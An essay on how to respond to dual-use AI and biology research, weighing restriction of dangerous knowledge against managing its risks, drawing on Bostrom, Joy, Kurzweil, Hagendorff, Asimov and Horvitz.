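# Restricting Dangerous Knowledge or Managing Its Risks: How to Respond to Dual-Use AI Research

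## What dual-use AI research is and what can be done about it

AI tools that help biologists design new proteins, including for medicines, can also redesign toxins. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, reports that he and his colleagues at the company used such tools to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, on a computer. The altered versions got past the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders.

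Dual-use research produces results that people can use for benefit and, if they intend it, for serious harm. One response is to restrict it, either by not doing the research or by keeping the results secret. The other is to do the research and learn to handle it safely.

### Dual-use research and information hazards

In its older sense, "dual-use" describes things that serve both civilian and military ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) applied the term to AI in that sense and in the broader sense of serving both beneficial and harmful ends. The most careful official wording comes from biology. A United States Government policy (2024) defined dual-use research as legitimate research that yields knowledge or products with both benevolent and harmful uses. It also defined a much smaller class, "dual use research of concern", as life-science work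 that can reasonably be expected to yield something that a person could turn into a significant threat with little or no modification. "Reasonably" means that people with the relevant expertise would give the outcome a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. Some such threshold is necessary, because even a faster sorting algorithm could help somebody do harm. The government replaced the policy in July 2026, according to a notice from ASPR, the federal agency for health preparedness (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), but the two definitions remain useful.

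Neither definition depends on the researcher's intent. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) argues that focusing on intentions misses how risks arise later, as research circulates and other people repurpose it. Safety research can also be dual-use. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a guide for students, gives the example of a benchmark that tests whether AI models can assist with dangerous biology. Developers can use it to find and limit this capability, but a malicious person could use it to pick the most helpful model.

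Dual-use research can create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, though that can hurt people too. Convergence Analysis, a research group, has tried to correct two common misreadings of the term. In the cases that matter most, the harm falls on others, not on whoever has the information, as some people assume from examples like film spoilers. A hazard is also only a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Where nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the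 label to biological research as a whole.

Bostrom lists about thirty kinds of information hazard, four of which are relevant to AI research. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs, and sometimes just learning that somebody else has succeeded helps a good deal.

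Attention hazard is less obvious, since it can arise from ideas and data that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to find the effective ways to do harm among countless possibilities. If a country's experts talk constantly about defence against viral attack, they tell the adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

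Enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy becomes stronger by learning something. It is defined by the effect of information rather than its form, so it can overlap with the other kinds of hazard. A burglar, for example, benefits from knowing where the money is and when the owner will be home. Military research creates the same risk on a larger scale, since spies steal the blueprints of new weapons and rivals copy new tactics. Bostrom suggests that the United States might therefore hold back from developing electromagnetic-pulse weapons, because its heavy reliance on electronics would make it especially vulnerable to them.

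All four appear in the ricin case. The altered sequences are data. The discovery that protein-design tools can get a toxin past screening is an idea, and a competent reader could try to act on it without seeing the sequences. A paper in a leading journal draws attention to screening as a weak point. Each of these strengthens anyone who wants to make a toxin. Withholding only the sequences would remove the data hazard but leave much of the rest.

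Bostrom aims to catalogue the ways in which information can cause harm. He does not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, or try to determine how common or serious they are, and he accepts that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. At the end he sketches two opposed policies, one in which society decides which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede, and another in which it stays committed to free inquiry despite the harm it can cause. He does not choose between them, and his typology is not an argument for secrecy.

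### Where someone can intervene

People can respond to research that might be dangerous in four ways. *Forgoing* means not doing the research. *Withholding* means doing it but keeping some or all of the results secret. *Restricting* covers both forgoing and withholding. *Managing* means doing the research while limiting the harm, for instance by checking people's identity and purpose before giving them access, warning those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, or building defences and safeguards. *Open publication* means releasing everything to everyone. The choice comes up several times during a project.

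| Stage | Forgoing | Withholding | Managing | Open publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Leave the question alone | Take it on without announcing it | Assess the risk and design the study to lower it | Choose on scientific merit and announce the plan |
| Doing the work | Stop when a dangerous result comes into view | Work in confidence | Work under containment, with people who can build defences | Share results as they arrive |
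| Publishing the result | Too late for this result; decline the follow-up | Keep back the paper or part of it | Tell those who can fix the problem, then the public | Publish in full at once |
| Releasing code, data or weights | Never build the dataset or train the model | Keep the files in-house | Give copies to vetted people | Post the files for anyone to download |
| Controlling use | Offer no such capability | Use the system only in-house | Check users, monitor requests, cut off abusers | Let anyone use it for any purpose |

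Forgoing research is an option mainly in the first two rows. A team that already has its answer cannot unlearn it and can only decline to take the next step.

Funders can limit research by refusing to pay for it. A July 2026 policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have grave consequences for society (United States Government, 2026). The policy does not cover purely computational work, even software that designs novel biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. It does apply once somebody proposes to make the designed agent.

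AI researchers find it harder to judge a question beforehand. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested that assessing risks at the start of a project might threaten openness less than imposing restrictions at the end. But they conceded that much AI research develops very general capabilities, which people can use for many purposes. It is hard to reject a question because of an application nobody has thought of yet. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, still argues for early measures because AI is so difficult to govern. The choice of question also depends on how researchers can handle the results. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), some research is too hazardous to conduct at all, while other research is worth conducting even though it generates hazardous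 information, partly because researchers can protect what they find.

Experiments can have unexpected results, so a decision made at the outset cannot be final. Under the 2026 American policy, a federally funded scientist whose work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

The later stages overlap in practice. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of self-spreading malicious software, reports its finding but omits or blurs some operational details. The research team keeps the source code to itself, and its university is setting up a process for qualified researchers to request it for defensive purposes.

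Whittlestone and Ovadya allow for partial release by splitting the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes four levels of restriction. At the first, everything is public. At the second, the team removes details such as attack prompts or the model itself and logs its reasons. At the third, it shares sensitive material only with vetted outsiders. At the fourth, it immediately announces that the material exists and why it is withholding it, then releases it when the risk has fallen or defences exist. Navaie compares this approach to that of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. Outsiders can check much of the evidence for a claim without receiving the means to repeat the dangerous part.

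Many researchers never deliberately choose how to respond to dual-use risks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their work was dual-use, but in only 15% did they report any countermeasure specific to it. In 43%, they released no code but did not give security as the reason, so this figure is weak evidence of how much the field withholds for safety. Full openness is also less of a default than its supporters and critics tend to assume. Whittlestone and Ovadya had already observed that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that others can easily run, and that their reasons for not doing so are often practical and commercial.

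### What can be called back

The value of deciding later to restrict research depends on what has already been released. Nobody can take back an idea, which may fit into a sentence that readers will remember. Methods are longer and easier to get wrong, but retracting a paper does not erase what its readers have learned. This matters for safety research, which has hazardous methods of its own. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could be sensitive to share.

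If the owner of a dataset, code or model weights takes down the download page, new users will have to look elsewhere, but anyone who already has a copy can keep and share it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards, so a company that wants to keep control of a model must also protect its weights from theft.

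With paid access, customers never hold the model. They send requests to a computer that the provider runs, so the provider can quickly tighten the safeguards or end a customer's access. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems that do sensitive research. Trusted institutions would reach these systems only through a monitored interface, with identity checks and detailed audits, and an attempt at misuse would end access instantly. Even with these controls, the provider cannot recall answers it has already given.

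These products also differ in how much skill they require. The idea of a fission bomb was useful only to physicists with a large budget. Working code supplies some of the skill its user lacks, and a capable model may supply much more. Released weights are as permanent as a published idea and as convenient as a finished tool, so releasing them probably deserves more thought beforehand than any other release discussed here.

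### Where restricting and managing overlap

A team that gives its code only to vetted researchers is both managing a risk and withholding the code from everyone else. Horvitz, in the Microsoft article, presents his scheme of vetted access as an alternative to secrecy, but it is still secrecy for the applicants whom reviewers turn down. Only forgoing the research avoids this overlap, because then insiders don't have the results either. When the research goes ahead, people who disagree about a case mostly disagree about what to withhold, from whom, for how long, and who should decide.

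The useful parts of dual-use research can sometimes be shared without the sensitive parts. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants wanted to share general insights from models of AI risk widely but give detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. Some thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which were also more sensitive.

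Restricting access to research still leaves some people with privileged access. Whittlestone and Ovadya feared that reduced openness would give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI, and that laboratories might use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. As a remedy, Navaie proposes a committee with independent members, who would sign a public log. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reviewing the restriction. If either were missing, that would be a reason to refuse the restriction. But such a committee would have no agreed way to weigh risks against benefits, a task Bostrom left undone, so two conscientious committees could reach opposite verdicts on the same paper. Even the life sciences, where the debate is much older, have no international standard for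 analysing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, as WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges.

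## The case for leaving some knowledge alone or keeping it secret

People who want to restrict research argue that some harms are so large and lasting that even a modest chance of them outweighs ordinary gains, so they do not have to compare every risk with every benefit. The best-known advocate of this view was Bill Joy, who had created much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) called on scientists to give up some lines of research altogether.

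### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy feared three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people. He thought a small group or even one person could use them to do enormous damage with knowledge alone, because they would need neither big facilities nor rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building an atomic bomb, by contrast, took rare materials and closely guarded information, and the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the twentieth century also tended to be large.

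Self-replication makes the danger worse. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a machine that copies itself can multiply after its release, so a laboratory accident might do as much harm as an attack. These technologies would also be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments had built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and other countries could detect the tests by their radioactivity. Companies, however, were developing the new technologies for sale, and nobody could neatly separate their military and commercial uses.

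Joy's argument depends mostly on his claim that knowledge alone would be enough to make a weapon. Governments can let the science behind a weapon circulate if they can guard a scarce material needed to make it, but otherwise they have only the knowledge to guard. Joy overstated his claim, at least for biology, because someone who designs a toxin on a computer still has to make it, often with DNA from companies that screen their orders. But every tool that makes the remaining steps easier brings the world closer to the one he described.

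Joy considered defences and rejected them. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere itself, as human immune systems sometimes attack the body. He added that shields against genetic engineering and robotics would face similar difficulties, but he did not work through either case.

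That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This would require forgoing whole research programmes. Joy wanted it done early because ideas, unlike uranium, don't need to be mined or refined, anyone can copy them, and they can't be taken back once they are out.

Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. In his account, the government realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that others, including hostile states and terrorists, could then duplicate them easily. The country would therefore be safer if nobody created them in the first place. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

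The reasoning applies well beyond weapons programmes. Wherever discovery is hard and copying is easy, followers learn mainly from the leader in their field. The precedent is weaker as a model for policy, because the United States gave up a class of weapons but kept microbiology, whereas Joy wanted to restrict knowledge with large commercial uses. He acknowledged that inspectors would struggle wherever forbidden work resembled legitimate work. He proposed verifying compliance on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories, with support from whistleblowers and an ethical oath for scientists. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. In an interview with the journalist John Markoff (2000), he also said he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

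### How much to relinquish

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he objected that the remedy was too broad. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it was the result of miniaturisation throughout industry and countless separate projects were pursuing it. The biotechnology that could produce a new pathogen could also produce treatments for cancer. If responsible researchers abandoned such a field, the work would continue underground, free of ethics and regulation, and only the least responsible people would have the deadly expertise.

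Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists not build devices that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own replication instructions. Permitted devices would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, which could refuse them. Researchers could still pursue nearly all of nanotechnology, but would give up the feature that makes an accident uncontrollable. Kurzweil thought he and Joy disagreed only about how narrow the relinquishment should be.

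The philosopher Max More was much harsher in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them medicine, wealth and military power, and that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He argued that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. He also feared that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the authoritarian. He could accept narrow, voluntary limits where a safer technical path existed. But since reckless developers would ignore even those, he wanted open societies to speed up their research and build defences.

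These replies defeat the case for giving up whole fields, at least without a world government to enforce it. Whether they also defeat the case for narrower restraint depends on how much other countries rely on the leader's work. A country that stops gains little and may fall behind if a dozen others can do the same work independently. But if the others mostly learn from the leader and the leader stops, the work that is supposed to continue underground may have nothing to build on. This was the reasoning behind the biological weapons decision.

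Kurzweil also used computer viruses to test Joy's pessimism about defences. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. An "immune system" of protective software evolved in response, and by his estimate the damage stayed below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He expected a far more intense response to anything deadly. But a computer's owner can wipe the machine and restore the files, and attackers and defenders have had many chances to learn from each other. A lethal pathogen might kill millions in its first outbreak, however intense the response.

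### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", gave Joy's worry a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it".

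Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

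Bostrom's main example is the invention of nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, hundreds of people would probably each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom notes that many of the same motives already drive malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, though far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

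Humanity has coped with every invention so far, but Bostrom attributes this to luck, and the history of nuclear testing gives him some support. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of six megatons, or eight at most. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion reached fifteen megatons. A decade earlier, their colleagues had relied on another calculation, which was correct, to conclude that the first atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere.

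A clean record also proves little. If one important invention in a thousand were a black ball, a civilisation that had made 500 important inventions would still have a 61% chance of having drawn no black balls. The record does rule out black balls being common, since at one in fifty the chance of drawing none would be practically nil. But the draws may be getting more dangerous, and centuries of safe experience with ploughs and steam engines is weak evidence about synthetic biology. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. That is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next one, but it is another appeal to the clean record and has the same weakness.

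The hypothesis supports secrecy less than one might expect. In Bostrom's story, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the expelled students speculate about the reason until some of them work it out. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure". He also rejects a general halt to technology, because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

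He does support giving up "particularly perilous directions of advancement". His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bombs easier to build. More generally, he wants researchers and funders to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers or soon after them. This can be worthwhile even if every possible technology will eventually exist.

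Only policing on an extraordinary scale would offer general protection against a black ball that anyone can use. Bostrom imagines a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software screens the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. He does not judge whether such a system would be desirable overall, and he warns that it could entrench despots.

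This weakens More's objection about coercion. Banning whole fields would require a lot of coercion, but frightened governments would probably impose far more, and in a hurry, after a black ball appeared. People who hate surveillance therefore have their own reason to support restraint in the few areas most likely to make surveillance seem necessary.

### Waiting when mistakes are permanent

A team that withholds a finding can still publish it next year, but publication cannot be undone. It can therefore make sense to wait even with a finding that will probably do good.

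Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 200, and nobody can yet tell which it will do. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If the team waits until the answer is clear, the benefit of a good finding falls from 10 to 8, but the team can keep a harmful one secret. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

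| Situation | Publish now | Wait, then decide | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | −11 | 7.2 | 0 |
| The possible harm is 50, not 200 | 4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Waiting teaches nothing, and the team publishes anyway | −11 | −12.8 | 0 |
| Somebody else has a 50% chance of publishing during the wait | −11 | −1.9 | −5.5 |

With the original figures, publishing is expected to do more harm than good, whether or not waiting is possible. The second row shows the effect of irreversibility. In that row, publishing at once is expected to do more good than harm, but waiting is still better because the team avoids the harm and keeps most of the benefit. Waiting is worse than publishing at once only when the possible harm is below 18.

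The result depends on the team learning something while it waits. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble later with less to gain, and with the original figures it would do better to stay silent permanently. The team does not need to be certain, though. If it recognized a harmful finding 64% of the time and never mistook a good one for harmful, waiting would do as well as permanent silence.

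Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that people could learn even this much. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he pointed out that DARPA, the American military research agency, built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying expensive computers for its contractors. Nobody foresaw what it would become. He added that people still could not say whether cars or nuclear power had been good for society on balance, so they could hardly choose in advance which technologies to forgo. His own forecast and Joy's both support his doubts about prediction. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, and Dertouzos saw nothing on the horizon that would lead to intelligent machines.

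This is a strong objection to giving up an entire technology, whose value depends on everything people later do with it, but a weaker objection to holding back a single result. A team can often find out within months whether a manufacturer has fixed a flaw, or whether a competent outsider can repeat an attack from the draft paper. Dertouzos advised carrying on and being ready to stop when danger is imminent. That works for dangers that give some warning, but Joy feared that the decisive breakthrough would come suddenly.

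The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes first. With the original figures, a 40% chance that somebody will reduces the value of waiting to zero. If ten laboratories have the same finding and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Bostrom describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". When many people share the same goals but judge the risks differently, the finding comes out as soon as one of them thinks publishing is safe, even if all the others are right to hold back.

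Even so, waiting beats publishing at once in every row where the team learns something. Restraint is less valuable if somebody else will do the same work anyway, but this common excuse does not make a bad bet worth taking. Bostrom adds that if a scientist's work did not bring a discovery forward, it would be a waste of time. If it does, stopping would delay the discovery, and a month's delay could matter when each month without a defence is dangerous.

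Restraint backfires when it lets a rival go first and that outcome is worse. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's scientists would have done if they had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted the whole world to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared Hitler would not wait. So the argument for waiting works best for a team with a clear lead, or for rivals who can agree to wait and check that everyone does.

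More had a different objection. He compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. In the same way, a large enough imagined disaster can justify restricting anything. A 0.1% chance of a harm worth 20,000 counts for as much as the 10% chance of 200 in the example. Whoever proposes a restriction should therefore give some evidence for the probability as well as describe the harm, though the objection does not refute the method.

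Estimates of the harm from delay need evidence too. More believed this harm was enormous, because people die every day of diseases that new technology might cure. In the second row of the table, waiting stops being the better choice once it loses more than about 5.6 of the 10 units of benefit, and delaying a medical advance could lose that much. More also believed that mere survival was not enough, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances. That disagreement is about values, so no calculation can settle it.

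### Forbidden knowledge in machine learning

Joy and Bostrom wrote mostly about whole technologies, but Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, applied the argument to individual papers and programs. He uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. People may forbid knowledge because of its nature, as some religions do, or because of the methods needed to get it, such as cruel experiments. Hagendorff deals only with knowledge whose release would cause harm. He includes techniques, such as ways of generating fake video, and what programs can reveal about a person, such as signs of mental illness.

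He gives five criteria for assessing a result:

- how much harm it could do, from minor harm to individuals up to casualties across a society
- how soon someone could use it for harm
- how easily people can get hold of it
- how much skill they would need
- whether anyone would notice its emergence or misuse

He also suggests asking whether the harm would be permanent, whether investigators could trace its source and whether anyone could put it right.

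A research team can withhold some details without keeping all its work secret. Hagendorff ranks eight levels of availability, from an idea through pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) and trained models to a finished product. The fewer details a team releases, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the work. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional players at six-player poker, released only the pseudocode, to avoid harming online poker.

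A harder case is Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang's report that a neural network could detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They recognised that this threatened the safety of gay men and women, but argued that if they kept silent, people could not protect themselves and lawmakers could not act. Hagendorff advises greater caution with such research and suggests that their hopes for a tolerant society may be naive. John Leuner later replicated the study and kept the source of his photographs secret, but this could not do much, because anyone hostile to gay people already knew from the first paper that the idea was worth trying.

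The criteria help a reviewer describe a danger but not decide what to do about it, because none of them measures the good a result would do, and Hagendorff sets no weights or threshold. He answers the excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway. He says that others only might, and studies suggest that people imitate restraint as well as recklessness. But he accepts that several groups often make the same discovery, and his examples show how hard it is to reverse a release. The makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it soon after launch, but people could still use it through other websites.

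Labelling knowledge as forbidden may also advertise it, as Thatcher's ban advertised *Spycatcher*. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. He later suggested this had happened with bird flu research, where a public argument over whether to publish the results drew more attention to them than publication would have.

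The warning applies to suppression that people can see, and a team that quietly drops a question sends no such signal. Bostrom acknowledges that successful secrets leave no public trace, so the known cases probably make secrecy look worse than it is. But outsiders cannot check whether quiet restraint is justified. Under Navaie's scheme, a team announces at once that it is withholding something, giving up some of the protection of silence in return for accountability. Hagendorff's proposed state agency would make a similar trade by keeping some AI knowledge classified while telling the public that it exists.

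Hagendorff wants to limit how researchers share their findings, but not their pursuit of legitimate questions. He argues that most machine learning has too many uses for restrictions on basic research to make sense, and that even narrow limits on applied work would intrude on scientific freedom. Computer security researchers can withhold the details of a flaw until the software has a patch, but some harmful uses of machine learning may never have one. In those areas, he still writes that researchers have an ethical duty not to do the research or not to publish it, an exception that fits awkwardly with his opposition to restricting research itself. When no patch is coming, not doing the research is safer than keeping it secret, because the result could leak at any time and there would still be no defence against it.

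## The case for learning to handle danger: Asimov and Horvitz

The opposing view is that people should study dangerous things to learn how to handle them. Horvitz recommended this in *Science* in 2017, quoting Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer and biochemist, who had written that he could not believe "the solution was ignorance".

### Asimov's quarrel with the robot story

The words come from "The Story Behind the Robot Novels", a 1983 essay that introduces a later edition of *The Caves of Steel* (Asimov, 1953), a novel about a detective with a robot partner. Kirtley (2009), in *Isaac Asimov on Technology and Inspiration*, notes that the essay appeared as a foreword in several of the robot books.

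In the essay, Asimov explains why he began writing about robots in 1939, when he was nineteen. In the stories he had grown up with, robots nearly always destroyed their makers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Asimov found such gloom unsurprising in a play from 1921, so soon after a war with tanks, aeroplanes and poison gas. But writers kept repeating the plot and its moral that "there are some things Man was not meant to know".

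Asimov rejected the moral. He thought that if knowledge was dangerous, the solution "had to be wisdom", by which he meant facing a danger and learning to handle it safely. He added that any technological advance can be dangerous. Fire has been dangerous from the start, and speech even more so, but people would not be human without them.

Asimov had made the same complaint in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), where he said he resented the "purely faustian interpretation of science". Faust is the scholar of legend who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge. On this interpretation, disaster is the punishment for seeking knowledge, so an engineer has nothing to fix. Asimov's robots were, in a phrase quoted in Waldrop's *A Question of Responsibility* (1987), "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". When a machine fails, somebody can find the cause and change the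 design. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* fits the engineering view better than the films do, because the novel's creature turns violent only after its maker has abandoned it.

People often quote a shorter line of Asimov's, from a different book, that knowledge can create problems but "it is not through ignorance that we can solve them". Today in Science History's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Ignorance* traces it to page 15 of *Asimov's New Guide to Science* (1984), and also has a looser version, about science causing problems, for which it gives no source. The line quoted here appears in the book's opening chapter, *What Is Science?* (Asimov, 1985). There Asimov answers people who blame scientists for overpopulation, pollution and the depletion of the earth's resources, and he wants the public to learn more science. These problems already existed, and solving them would obviously take knowledge,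 so the line has little bearing on whether to begin research that might create a new danger. The passage in the robot essay is more relevant because it deals with knowledge that is itself dangerous.

### The Three Laws as safeguards

Asimov thought of robots as "engineering devices with built-in safeguards". In December 1940 he and his editor, John W. Campbell, began putting the safeguards into words. These became the Three Laws of Robotics, which appeared in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". Asimov later argued that people already expect every tool to follow much the same laws.

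| Law | What a robot must do | The same rule for an ordinary tool |
|---|---|---|
| First | Never injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing | Be safe to use |
| Second | Obey people, unless this would break the First Law | Do its job well, unless this would harm the user |
| Third | Protect itself, unless this would break the First or Second Law | Stay intact, unless its use or somebody's safety requires its destruction |

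Asimov's examples of everyday safeguards were knife hilts, staircase banisters, the insulation on electric wiring and the safety valves of pressure cookers. His robots needed similar safeguards. In a passage quoted in Giant Freakin Robot's *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*, he wrote that good design keeps a machine from attacking the person who made it.

The comparison between a knife's hilt and the First Law is inexact. A hilt protects only the person holding the knife and, if anything, makes the knife a better weapon. The First Law protects everyone, even from the robot's owner. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, points out that it prevents people from using a robot as an accomplice in assault or murder. Dual-use research needs this kind of safeguard, which kitchen knives lack.

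Asimov could write this protection into his fictional world. In his later stories, the Laws are so deeply embedded in the mathematics of robot brains that nobody knows how to design a working brain without them. A roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* believes that redeveloping the theory from scratch would take a century. Clarke notes that the manufacturer also leases its robots and never sells them, so it can withdraw old models after at most 25 years. It is easy to favour managing danger over restricting knowledge when nobody can build an unsafe version and the maker can recall every copy, but neither condition holds once a model's weights are released.

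### Horvitz's editorial

Horvitz, then director of Microsoft Research Labs, published his editorial "AI, people, and society" in *Science* on 7 July 2017. Deep learning had recently brought surprising improvements in pattern recognition, which prompted both excitement and many worries.

Some people feared superintelligent machines that nobody could control, while others worried about more immediate problems. Programs that guide decisions in medicine and criminal justice might pick up biases hidden in their data and be unable to explain their conclusions. It was unclear how law and ethics should treat decisions made by autonomous systems. Governments or companies could use AI for surveillance or precisely targeted persuasion, criminals could use it too, and military uses could be destabilising. AI might also put people out of work and widen inequality.

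Horvitz called for focused studies, continued monitoring, and joint work between computer scientists and psychologists, economists, lawyers and other social scientists. For the longer term, he wanted people who disagreed about superintelligence to talk to each other and spell out how events might unfold. He also wanted help from engineers who specialise in security, verification (checking that software meets its specification) and failsafe design, which leaves a system in a harmless state when something breaks. He closed with Asimov's passage and added that AI's path should be guided by "intellectual curiosity, care, and collaboration". Horvitz writes that Asimov "concludes" with the passage, but it comes near the beginning of Asimov's essay.

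Horvitz named several institutions as signs of progress. The oldest was a study of long-term AI futures that he had commissioned in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalls that one group in the study looked at near-term issues, one at more speculative long-term outcomes and one at law and ethics. The study's remit, published by AAAI, included whether to write guidelines for research and policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) lists the 25 panellists, who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

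According to the panel's other chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, the organisers modelled the meeting on one held at the same place, Asilomar, in 1975 about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had voluntarily paused some of those experiments, and at the 1975 meeting they agreed to resume most of them under containment and postpone the most dangerous. The model for learning to handle AI therefore included restricting some research as well as managing its risks.

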